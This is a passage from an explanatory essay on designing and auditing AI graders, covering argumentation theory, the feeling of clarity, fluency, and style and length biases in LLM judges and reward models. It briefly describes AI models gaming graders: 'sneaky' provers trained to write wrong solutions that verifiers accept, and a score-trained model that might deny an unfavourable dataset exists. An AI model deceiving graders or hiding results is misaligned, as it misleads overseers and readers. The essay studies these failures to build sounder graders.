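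The motive is equally self-serving in all three rows, but it doesn't always matter. Whatever the motive, the table makes the figures easier to find, and the fact about the single runs is still true. Disclosing the motive removes credit only where the feature had no value of its own and served as a sign of something else, such as care or justified confidence.

After a specifier works through such a table, an auditor can check whether the grader behaves accordingly. Suppose a merit grader gives the plain report 6.0 and the polished one 6.8. The auditor adds the same note to both prompts, saying that the writer knows reports with tables tend to score higher, and the scores become 5.7 and 5.8. The plain report's loss of 0.3 suggests that the note made the grader more suspicious in general. The polished report's lead shrank from 0.8 to 0.1, so most of the credit for polish disappeared when the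 note was added. Without the plain report as a control, the auditor would have seen only the polished report's one-point drop and might have blamed all of it on the layout.

The grader's reaction doesn't settle whether it was manipulated. Levy warns that asking whether people would endorse an influence if they knew about it often gives the wrong answer, because people have mistaken ideas about how they reason. Many believe that emotion only distorts judgment, for example, and would reject an emotional reaction that served them well. Similarly, a grader might stop giving credit for a helpful table if a note makes it sound like a trick. The test can also fail the other way, since the smell of cookies still influences people who know all about it. The specifier should therefore first decide whether the score should stand, then treat any difference in the grader's behaviour as an error to investigate.

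### The information test

Some features don't matter in themselves to a merit score but may still be signs of quality, as a careful table may be a sign of a careful team. For these, the specifier can also ask whether the feature still indicates quality once writers aim for it.

Bayes' theorem gives the answer in numbers. If $G$ means that a piece of work is good, $B$ that it is bad and $F$ that it has the feature, then

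$$P(G \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(F \mid G)\,P(G) + P(F \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

Suppose that half of all reports are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones are polished. Among 100 good and 100 bad reports, 120 are polished, and 80 of those are good. Learning that a report is polished therefore raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 67%. A grader with no other evidence would be right to take polish into account.

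Now suppose that writers find out. Polish is cheap, so the bad reports catch up:

| Situation | Good reports with polish | Bad reports with polish | Chance that a polished report is good | Chance that a plain report is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writers aim at polish | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| While they are catching up | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Once nearly everyone does it | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

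In the last row, polish is equally common in good and bad work, so the grader can't use it to tell them apart. Its value as evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which was 2 and is now 1. The quality of the reports has not changed.

A grader that learned from the first row and never updated would still give every polished report a 67% chance of being good, which is now 17 points too high. It would be even further off on plain reports, giving them a 25% chance when the true figure is 50%, so the few writers who never took up the habit would suffer most.

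The same arithmetic shows how far Levy's argument can help a specifier. By his standard, responding to polish counts as good reasoning in the first row, where it reliably improves the grader's judgment, but not in the last, where it doesn't, even though the grader is the same in both. Levy allows that a mechanism may support good reasoning only in the domain for which it evolved. A grader's equivalent domain is the set of writers whose work it learned from, and training a new model against the grader's scores changes who the writers are.

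The percentages should also depend on the evidence the grader already has. If it has checked every step of a proof and found no gap, tidy notation adds almost no evidence that the proof is correct. Polish is most informative to a grader that can't judge the substance well, and such a grader is also the easiest to fool.

Signs of quality stay reliable longer when they are harder to add to bad work than to good work. One of Levy's examples is testimony that goes against the speaker's interests. Corrections of myths about Obama's health-care reform persuaded people on both sides when they came from Republicans, who had a motive to let the myths stand. The team's admission that it ran each method only once is somewhat persuasive for the same reason. But if a grader starts to reward such admissions, careless teams can add a line about limitations too, and having one will no longer distinguish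 careful teams from careless ones. What the line says can still be informative if the grader can check it.

A specifier can find out in advance whether a feature is likely to lose its value. An auditor can take reports that experts have judged to be bad, ask a language model to add the feature without changing the content, and record how often it succeeds. If the model can add headings and a table to 95 out of 100 bad reports, the specifier should expect those features to lose their value once training begins.

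## What argumentation theory allows a writer to do

Every writer decides what to put first, how to address the reader and which words to use, so a specifier needs to tell fair choices from unfair ones. Argumentation theory, the study of how people use reasons to convince each other, offers a way to do this. Its most detailed code of conduct comes from pragma-dialectics, an approach that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam.

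### The rules of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialecticians compare real arguments with an ideal "critical discussion", in which two people try to resolve a disagreement on its merits. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) describes four stages of this discussion. In the confrontation stage, the two people make clear what they disagree about. In the opening stage, they establish what they both accept. In the argumentation stage, one side defends its standpoint against the other's doubts, and in the concluding stage, they work out how far the defence succeeded.

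Ten rules apply to these stages. Breaking any of them is a fallacy because it makes the disagreement harder to resolve. A fallacy in this sense doesn't have to be an error of logic. Four of the rules matter most for grading written work.

| Rule | What a writer must do | How a report on methods A and B could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Defend a standpoint when someone questions it | "It is self-evident that method A is better." |
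| Relevance | Support the standpoint with arguments that bear on it | "Our team has won four awards." |
| Unexpressed premises | Take responsibility for what the argument leaves unstated, and don't pin unstated premises on others | "Supporters of method B assume that speed doesn't matter", when none of them does |
| Clear language | Avoid vague or ambiguous wording, and interpret other people's wording fairly | "Method A is better", without saying at what |

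The inflated report claims that method A "sets a new standard for the field". That follows only if the three datasets represent the whole field. The writer never states this premise but depends on it, so a grader can count it against the report if it is false. The rule also protects the writer of the plain report, which claims only that method A leads on three datasets. A grader shouldn't mark that report down for assuming that those datasets represent the field.

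Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels spent twelve years testing whether ordinary people share these standards. Participants read short dialogues and rated one contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Only one of the 24 kinds of fallacy scored above the midpoint of 4, while all the sound contributions used for comparison did. For example, presenting a standpoint as self-evident scored 3.04, compared with 4.68 for its sound counterpart. But the project tested only four of the ten rules, including just one from the table, the burden of proof.

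The researchers had also chosen clear-cut examples. In later experiments they disguised some of the fallacies, for instance by wording a threat to sound like friendly advice, and people found these versions less unreasonable. If AI graders respond similarly, an auditor who tests a grader only with textbook fallacies will overestimate how many it catches in real work.

### Strategic maneuvering

Writers want to win as well as to be reasonable. In *Strategic Maneuvering*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006) use the title term for the attempt to do both at once. A writer maneuvers by choosing among the available topics, adapting to the audience and picking presentational devices, such as repetition. These choices are legitimate until the wish to persuade leads the writer to break a rule of discussion, at which point the maneuvering has "derailed".

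Suppose that method A scored 5.0 points higher than method B on customer emails, 2.3 higher on chat logs and 1.0 lower on phone transcripts, which gives the average lead of 2.1. The report is for a product manager whose team mostly answers emails. This version is permitted:

> Your team mostly answers emails, so the email result matters most to you. Method A scored 5.0 points higher there. It scored 2.3 points higher on chat logs and 1.0 point lower on phone transcripts. We ran each method once per dataset.

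This version has derailed:

> Your team mostly answers emails, so the email result matters most to you. Method A scored 5.0 points higher on emails, 2.3 points higher on chat logs and 1.0 point lower on phone transcripts. We ran each method once per dataset, which everyone in the field accepts as conclusive. You should use method A for all your work unless someone can prove that method B is better.

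Both versions lead with the topic that favours method A, appeal to the manager's own needs and give the largest number a short sentence of its own. These choices can raise a reader-benefit score because they help the manager find what she needs, but they should not affect a merit score. The second version's only faults are at the end, where it presents a disputed premise as common ground, which breaks another of the ten rules, and shifts the burden of proof to anyone who doubts the recommendation. Both scores should be lower because of these faults.

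Fair and unfair moves often look alike, because a fallacy is usually a misuse of a move that has legitimate uses. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser add that the criteria for telling them apart depend partly on the setting. A lawyer in court can properly complete an argument by citing a legal code, but the same citation may not be an appropriate way to end a public debate. Whoever writes the grader's criteria therefore has to spell them out separately for each kind of work.

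### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Pragma-dialectics supplies rules but no scores. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, came closer to a rubric by sorting the main theories of argument quality into a single taxonomy with three branches:

| Dimension | Definition | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | The premises give good reason to accept the conclusion | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises |
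| Effectiveness | The argumentation persuades its target audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | The argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to the issue, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

Most presentation features belong to effectiveness. Three annotators rated 304 short texts from debate websites on each dimension, from 1 to 3. Their effectiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their cogency ratings, but only 0.35 with clarity and 0.31 with emotional appeal. We can't conclude from this that sound arguments persuade more people, because the annotators judged how persuasive a text seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed any minds. The same people also gave all the ratings, so a good impression of an argument could have raised its scores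 for both cogency and effectiveness.

The annotators also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two who agreed most reached 0.26 for emotional appeal and 0.51 for overall quality.

Researchers still use the taxonomy to test language models. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models compare pairs of arguments for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, which correspond to the three branches. The best model's agreement with human choices was 0.49 on a similar scale. Only one crowdworker had judged each pair, so it is unclear how much better a second person would have matched those choices, and stronger models have since appeared. A specifier who uses these dimensions as rubric criteria should first check how closely human experts agree on them for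 the kind of work being graded.

### Whether to reward effectiveness

Aristotle gave the classic defence of rhetoric, which he understood as the ability to see what is persuasive in a given case. He argued that true and just claims are naturally stronger than their opposites, so when they lose, their speakers are to blame. He also thought that exact knowledge alone cannot convince some audiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* paraphrases him as saying that it isn't enough to have things to say, and that one must also know how to express them. On this view, a correct safety warning that nobody heeds has a real defect, which a grader should not ignore.

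But Aristotle also remarked that nobody teaches geometry in fine language. He criticised earlier handbooks for neglecting proof and teaching speakers to stir up pity and anger, which influence the judge but have nothing to do with the case.

If good arguments were always the most persuasive, a grader could safely reward persuasion. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) compares the two, using meta-analyses by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe:

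| What the message does | Number of studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| States its conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
| Identifies its sources | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out its supporting arguments more fully | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raises objections and refutes them, instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raises objections without refuting them, instead of ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |

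Good conduct mostly helps a little, but the last row is a problem for graders. In the carefully limited report, the team admits that chance may explain part of the gap between the methods. This is an objection to their own conclusion, and they can't refute it without running the methods again. A grader that rewarded persuasion would give them a reason to leave the admission out. The effect is small, but training could amplify it.

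A merit score should therefore exclude effectiveness. A reader-benefit score can reward components that help readers understand the work, such as clarity and arrangement, without rewarding persuasion, except when the work's purpose is to persuade, as with a fundraising letter. The score should then include persuasiveness, but the writer must still follow the rules of discussion. The specifier also needs evidence from the intended audience, since a letter that persuades an LLM judge may not persuade donors.

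### Appeals to authority

Van Eemeren and Garssen distinguish three faults within the traditional category of fallacious appeals to authority. A writer who offers a personal guarantee ("you can take it from me") evades the burden of proof. A writer who offers only their own good qualities as support breaks the relevance rule. A writer who cites someone with no expertise in the subject misuses a form of argument that would be sound with a proper expert.

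The philosopher Douglas Walton developed a more detailed test, in which an expert's opinion gives a provisional reason to accept a claim, and anyone who doubts it can ask six critical questions. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, uses these questions to judge how much trust an expert's opinion deserves. The table applies them to two sentences the team might add to its report. The first is "Professor Lee, who heads a famous laboratory, considers method A the best available." The second is "Lee's team ran both methods five times on the email dataset and found a gap of 4.1 points (results attached)."

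| Walton's question | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | Fame is weak evidence | The attached work can be judged directly |
| Is the source an expert in this field? | Unclear | Yes, if the attached tests were competent |
| What exactly did the source assert? | "Best", without a measure | A gap of 4.1 points on one dataset |
| Is the source personally reliable? | Unclear | Unclear, but the data reduce the need for trust |
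| Do other experts agree? | Unclear | The team's own single run gave a similar gap, 5.0 |
| What evidence supports the assertion? | None given | Five runs of each method |

*Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) objects that answering such questions requires already knowing who is an expert in which field. This is a serious difficulty for an LLM judge, which may fall back on famous names. Questions about what the source asserted and on what evidence are safer, because a grader can answer them from a document. Some of the other questions may not suit the work. Van Eemeren and Garssen note that asking whether a witness is reliable is proper in a criminal trial, but that such a question is inappropriate in an academic debate.

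A famous name can be a sign of quality, but any writer can add one, so it will stop being informative once graders reward it. A specifier can instead give credit only for sources that the grader has opened and found to support the claim. If the grader can't access the sources, a citation should add nothing to a merit score, since the writer may have invented it. A reader-benefit score has the same problem, because an invented reference wastes the reader's time.

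### Emotion and flattery

The relevance rule excludes a defence that relies only on emotion, but writers may still express emotion. The useful test is whether the emotion fits the facts, meaning that a well-informed reader would feel it about as strongly. Suppose a hospital device failed in 2 of 50 tests. If it monitors patients' breathing, "this failure rate is alarming" is a fair description. If it reminds patients of appointments, the same sentence exaggerates. Calling the breathing monitor's failures "a minor issue" would be just as misleading, because it understates the danger.

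A merit score should credit the facts about the failures. Emotion that fits those facts adds nothing, but emotion that doesn't fit should lower the score because it makes the problem seem more or less serious than it is. A reader-benefit score can credit fitting urgency if it helps the hospital act in time. These distinctions need testing in practice, since Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone still sways LLM judges from 2026.

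Flattery is a simpler case, because a sentence like "An expert reader like you will see at once why method A is superior" contains no information about method A and so should earn nothing in either score. A grader only has to decide whether flattery deserves points, not whether it is wrong, so it can set aside an old argument for tolerating flattery. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, recounts how William Schrier defended rhetoric in 1930 by pointing out that people accept plenty of other non-rational persuasion, such as jingles and attractive models in advertising, so it seems inconsistent to object only when a speaker flatters an audience. Breakey agrees that such influences are less worrying when people can expect or avoid them.

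A grader should still distinguish flattery from accurate feedback. If a student asks for help with a proof, "your second step is correct" tells the student something useful that the grader can check, unlike "What a brilliant question!"

### True sentences that mislead together

Suppose the team leaves out the phone transcripts and writes, "Method A scored 5.0 points higher on customer emails and 2.3 points higher on chat logs." Both figures are correct, but the manager will work out an average lead of 3.65 points instead of 2.1, and she won't learn that method A did worse on phone calls.

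Breakey calls one form of this "rational manipulation", because the persuader offers only good reasons and manipulates by leaving others out. It has five conditions. Here, the writer wants the manager to believe that method A is better, and sincerely believes it too. The writer knows a true fact that the manager might count against that conclusion, and deliberately withholds it because they fear it would mislead her. Finally, the manager has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

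Breakey argues that this wrongs people even if the conclusion is true. They haven't agreed to hear only part of the evidence, and the persuader has taken over a judgment that was theirs to make. If they later discover the missing fact, they may also abandon the belief and stop trusting the writer. A grader can ignore the condition about sincerity, since the manager loses the same information whether the writer is well-meaning or cynical.

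Some philosophers think withholding evidence can be justified. Stephen John argues that openness about how science works can make people doubt well-supported findings, such as global warming, because they have an idealised picture of research and mistake normal practices for misconduct. He concludes that experts' duties should depend on what helps non-experts reach true beliefs. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. More usefully for grading, he also warns that persuaders tend to overrate their own judgment, so a grader can't take the writer's word that a missing result would only have confused the reader.

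Breakey allows writers to put their strongest evidence first and to leave out weaker points when space is short, though this excuse weakens as a text gets longer. Hiding an awkward fact in the small print still counts as suppressing it. Someone who writes for a wide audience can't address every reader's particular concerns. Readers expect salespeople and advocates to be one-sided, so a grader of legal briefs needs a different rule from a grader of research reports.

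A workable rule for the team's report is that the writer must include any result from the same study that the manager would count against the conclusion. The phone result takes only seven words ("and 1.0 point lower on phone transcripts"), so lack of space doesn't justify omitting it. Enforcing the rule is harder, because nothing in the shortened report shows that a third dataset exists. The grader needs the team's full record of experiments.

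### When nobody answers back

A critical discussion has two sides. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser describe how the parties in a court case stop trying to persuade each other and try to convince a judge, who decides after hearing both. An AI grader also acts as a judge, but most graders read only one side. The duty to defend a standpoint on request then has little force, because nobody is there to make the request.

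A developer could have a second model play the opponent and question the writer before the grader decides. The opponent might ask whether the team tested any other datasets. An honest writer would mention the phone transcripts, but a model trained to raise its score might deny they exist, so the grader would still need the record.

An option that takes less effort is to ask whether the work answers the objections its intended readers are likely to raise. This is the last component of reasonableness in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy. It is a demanding standard, at least for short texts. By majority vote, their annotators gave 231 of the 304 debate texts the lowest score for it and only one the highest. A grader that required it for a good score would fail almost all such texts.

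The theory also doesn't determine how many points a grader should deduct for a broken rule. One vague word and a false claim of expert consensus are both fallacies by pragma-dialectical standards, but the false claim could harm the manager far more. The specifier has to set the penalties according to the decision the score will inform.

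## Clarity, formatting and length

The rules of discussion let writers choose order, layout and length, but don't settle which choices should earn points. Clarity most deserves credit. But a text can feel clear to readers who haven't understood it, so a specifier needs a way to distinguish clarity that helps readers understand from the mere feeling of clarity.

### Why clarity deserves credit

A clear text is quicker to understand, easier to check and, if it is wrong, easier to refute. Suppose the report on methods A and B includes a table with one row per dataset. The manager sees at once that method A did worse on phone transcripts, which she couldn't work out from the average lead of 2.1 points. If the table takes the team an hour to make and saves each of thirty readers ten minutes, it saves four hours overall.

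Clear claims are also riskier for the writer. "Method A scored 5.0 points higher on customer emails" is false if the score sheet has a different number, but no particular result would contradict "Method A shows strong potential across communication settings."

Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They found that training a model only to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems can make its solutions less legible. To counter this, they trained small "verifier" models to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong ones that it would accept. As training went on, people working under time limits became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions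 and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. Depending on what its training rewards, a model can therefore learn to write in ways that make mistakes easier or harder for readers to catch.

### How the feeling of clarity can mislead

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. People face far more questions than they have time to settle, so they need a quick way to decide when to stop thinking about one. Nguyen hypothesizes that they often go by feeling, investigating further if they are confused and moving on if the matter seems clear. He regards this as a sensible habit for people with limited time, but it means that anyone who can create the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

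Real understanding lets people sort new cases, see how facts connect, and explain things to others, so Nguyen argues that a manipulator can fake the feeling of understanding with a system that makes all of this feel easy. Conspiracy theories do this well, because they use one hidden enemy to explain both every event and why outsiders disagree. The imitation can be incomplete, since it only has to last until people stop investigating. An honest writer has to fit the explanation to the facts, but a manipulator can choose whichever explanation feels clearest. A grader that scores work by how clear it feels therefore gives dishonest writers an advantage.

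The deception can be unintentional. Nguyen's other main example is institutional numbers such as the Human Development Index, which reduces the quality of life in a country to one score. Institutions have good reasons to want such numbers, but a single figure can make a complicated question seem settled. The average lead of 2.1 points has the same effect on a small scale. It is correct and easy to remember, but a manager who thinks it settles the matter won't ask about phone calls.

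Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, makes the stronger claim that the experience of clarity can sometimes compel belief even against contrary evidence. If so, a correction later in a response may not undo the effect of a clear but mistaken opening.

A grader that gives smooth text higher marks without checking it as thoroughly is most dangerous where mistakes are hard to detect. If engineers have a bad theory of bridges, their bridges fall down, but a bad theory of morality or of a complex social problem has no such obvious test. A specifier can therefore be fairly relaxed about rewarding clarity in code that comes with tests, but should be more careful with policy memos and research proposals. The problem doesn't depend on whether an LLM judge has feelings, and an auditor can measure whether a grader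 treats smooth text this way.

### Whether ease is a sign of truth

One ingredient of this feeling is processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in a piece of information. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews evidence that people treat fluency as a sign of truth. In one experiment, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text on the screen contrasted strongly with its background. In another, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to believe it, even when they don't remember seeing it before.

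Reber and Unkelbach defend fluency as a cue to truth, although relying on it here looks like a simple error, since the contrast of the text has nothing to do with where Osorno is. They count a belief as justified if the process behind it produces right answers more often than chance. Repeated statements are easier to process, so ease suggests that a person has encountered a statement before. If most statements people encounter are true, most of those that feel familiar are true as well.

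Let $t$ be the share of easy statements that are true, and $j$ the share that people judge to be true. If people accept true and false ones equally often, then

$$P(\text{accurate}) = t\,j + (1-t)(1-j)$$

In one experiment, people accepted about 60% of the statements they had seen before. If 90% of such statements are true, people's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$, better than guessing. If only 30% are true, it is 0.46, worse than guessing.

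The defence holds only if more than half of the statements a person has met are true and the person has nothing else to go on, such as knowledge of the subject or the source. The calculation also treats accepting a false statement as no worse than rejecting a true one, and assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy. Under that last assumption, ease can't help anyone tell true statements from false ones, just as polish couldn't once every writer had adopted it. The accuracy then comes entirely from the fact that most statements the person meets are true.

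Reber and Unkelbach regard the assumption as cautious. The Great Pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often. But *Truth feels easy* gives a reason to doubt it. In its five experiments, with 712 participants, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false. When they didn't know whether a statement was true, its actual truth made no difference to how easy it felt. So ease seems to reflect what people already believe, and it is least informative when they don't already know the answer.

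Graders rarely meet the conditions for relying on fluency. They can examine the work itself instead. On a hard task, most answers may be wrong, and accepting a false result may do much more damage than rejecting a true one. Writers also control most of what makes a report easy to read.

Experience can reverse the link between ease and belief, at least in people. Unkelbach had some participants practise on statements where every easy-to-read one was false. Afterwards they tended to trust the statements that were harder to read. The practice used differences in text contrast, but the habit carried over to repetition, so they also tended to trust new statements over repeated ones.

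Text that is easy to read can also hide mistakes. If a quiz asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark, the usual answer is "two", even from people who know the story is about Noah. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that more people noticed the trick when the question was in a hard-to-read font. However, the same font made people less likely to answer an ordinary question correctly, and pooled data from 16 other experiments showed no benefit from hard-to-read fonts on reasoning problems. Writers shouldn't make reports harder to read on purpose.

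### Counting the errors that readers catch

A grader could credit features that help readers find errors and give nothing for those that only make the text feel easier. A table with one row per dataset should earn credit because it shows figures that readers can compare. Putting "Method A beat method B" in bold probably won't, since it gives them nothing more to check.

An auditor can test such guesses by planting errors in a text and counting how many readers catch. Medical researchers have used this method to study peer review. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which they took three papers that a journal had already accepted and added nine major errors and five minor ones to each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ* read each paper. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*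 notes that the researchers had also removed the authors' names, so that reputation couldn't influence the reviewers. The study didn't compare different ways of presenting the same paper, but that takes only a small change to the method:

1. Start with reports that experts have checked, and plant errors of several kinds, such as a total that doesn't add up or a conclusion that the figures don't support. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a set of five medical manuscripts with ten errors each, which the researchers created by deliberately breaking reporting guidelines. They chose older papers so that the trainee doctors were unlikely to have read them.
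2. Write two versions of each report with the same errors and about the same length, one with the feature and one without it. A language model can help. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo rewrote texts to be easier or harder at roughly constant length, and human judges did find the easier versions easier. Someone then has to check that the planted errors are still there, because a model may correct them without being asked.
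3. Give each reader one version, chosen at random, and a fixed amount of time.
4. Count the planted errors that readers catch and the false alarms they raise, and ask them how clear the text felt.

If false alarms weren't counted, a version that made readers suspicious of everything would do well. False alarms can be very common. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) describes a manual check of 160 errors that annotators had marked in news-style text. An estimated 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's writing were real, compared with 9% in articles by people.

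The results of a test on the team's report might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | How clear it felt (1 to 7) | Planted errors caught (out of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Plain, with a table of results by dataset | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Plain, with bold text and smoother sentences | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

In this case, the grader should reward the table but not the bold text or smoother sentences. The version with those last two features felt clearest, but its readers caught fewer errors than readers of the plain version.

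The number of readers needed depends on the size of the effect. For one paper in the peer-review study, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. With that much variation, an auditor would need about 25 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 errors, and about 160 to detect a difference of 0.6. Language models could do a cheaper first round. Kirchner and Chen found that training against small verifiers also helped human checkers, which gives this approach some support, but people should confirm the result if the intended readers are human.

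Readers can't catch the omission of a dataset that the report never mentions, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The measure also doesn't show whether readers can use what they read, so for a reader-benefit score the auditor should add a few questions about the content, such as which method did better on phone calls.

### How judges respond to style

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* tests whether AI judges can distinguish good ideas from good presentation. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 research ideas from NeurIPS and ICLR papers. Each idea has 15 versions, either kept from the original or written by a language model. Some versions change only the style, for example by adding words, confidence or a grand vision. Others change the substance: a "hollow" version keeps the persuasive language but loses its support, a "flawed" one contains weak logic, and an "enriched"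 one has more real content. The rest combine both kinds of change, such as a flawed idea in confident language.

The researchers use three measures:

- **Style Bias Index:** the average gap, in either direction, between a judge's score for a restyled idea and its score for a simple paraphrase. Lower is better.
- **Substance Recognition Rate:** how often the judge gives the version with stronger substance the higher score.
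- **Adversarial Win Rate:** how often a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language.

Four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566 on the bias index, 50.4% on substance recognition and 55.4% on the adversarial comparison. Ties count as failures for both rates, so rates near 50% don't mean the judges were guessing. The judges also differed widely from one another. When they saw no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B recognised the stronger substance 86% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 2%. All four are open models, much weaker than the strongest judges available in 2026.

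An audit that checks only whether restyling changes the scores can pass a useless grader. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, gave nearly everything the same score when its prompt included literature from the field. Its bias index was therefore only 0.078, but it scored zero on both of the other measures.

Style affected clarity scores most, shifting them by an average of 1.185 points, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. The researchers treat all these shifts as bias, which is too strict for clarity. A wordy version with a grand vision may actually be less clear, in which case its clarity score should change. The shift in feasibility is harder to justify, because visionary language doesn't make an experiment easier to run. The bias index also counts random noise as bias, since it adds up shifts in both directions.

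Some of the rewrites may have changed the content as well. Human annotators judged that 93.1% of 320 sampled pairs kept the scientific substance, but only 87.5% did for the version with the most hype. Restyling still replaced 15.9% of the top 30 ideas, so a funder with money for 30 projects would have backed about five different ones because of the wording.

Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring barely helped. It left the bias index at 0.581 and raised the two rates only to 55.1% and 57.1%. The researchers had more success with a small trained model that identifies each text's style and warns the judge about it. The two rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%, but the bias index fell only slightly, to 0.501. This means the judges became much better at recognising substance but not much less sensitive to style.

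The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues also shows how far AI graders differ from people on each feature. They made the version without the feature by having a language model remove it from the exaggerated version. Because both versions had been through the rewriting model, its own habits were less likely to affect the comparison.

| Exaggerated feature | How often AI graders chose it | How often people chose it |
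|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% (reward models) | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% (reward models) | Much less often |
| Extra length | 60.1% (reward models) | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% (reward models) | 20.9% |
| Flattery | About 75% to 85% (LLM judges) | About 50% |

People liked lists as much as the reward models did, so a grader that penalised all lists would match readers' preferences less well. That supports giving lists some credit in a reader-benefit score, at least for short factual questions like those in this study. It doesn't show that lists help readers find errors.

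The reward models' fault on jargon was that they showed no real preference, choosing it slightly less than half the time, while people disliked it. They disagreed with people more often than if they had chosen at random at that rate, which would have produced disagreement about 49% of the time. Their choices therefore gave no useful indication of which jargon people would accept. The rewriting prompt asked for language suited to technical readers, who might have been more tolerant of jargon, but the questions came from ordinary chatbot users. One sample answer explains that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

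Vagueness fits Nguyen's description of false clarity, because a vague answer seems to give the whole picture but contains few claims that a reader could check. In one example, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference models chose one that touched on many themes and said little about any of them. The evidence on vagueness is somewhat weaker than the rest, because the questions needed expertise and three of the researchers did the judging themselves.

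### Coverage and padding

When judging length, a grader should treat coverage, which gives readers information they need, differently from padding, which they could lose without missing anything. To tell them apart, the grader can imagine deleting a passage and ask whether readers could still answer the same questions about the work. "We ran each method once per dataset" is coverage because it helps readers judge how far to trust the result. "Choosing the right method is an important decision for any modern organisation" is longer, but readers would lose no information if it were deleted.

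Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a similar division to explain why LLM judges prefer long answers. They propose that the quality $Q$ a judge sees in an answer $z$ to a question $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer can't be predicted from the question. Repeating a paragraph adds words but almost no entropy.

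To test the idea, they used GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, and so did long answers full of broad, unrelated details, so this judge wasn't simply rewarding length. When they asked only for more or less information, detailed answers beat the originals, and the originals beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to about 70%.

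But a detail can add information in this sense without adding coverage. The height of the Great Pyramid would be surprising in an answer about heart disease, so it would add entropy, but it wouldn't help the reader. Whether a detail counts as coverage depends on what the reader needs to know. A specifier can list the questions the reader needs answered in advance and have the grader check how many the work answers.

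Hu and colleagues' remedy is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This removes the advantage of padding, but it also removes much of the credit for coverage, because a thorough answer is no longer compared with shorter ones. The method is better suited to judging how well writers use a given length than to judging how long an answer should be.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length overrides correctness in reward models' scores. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often five reward models scored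 the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

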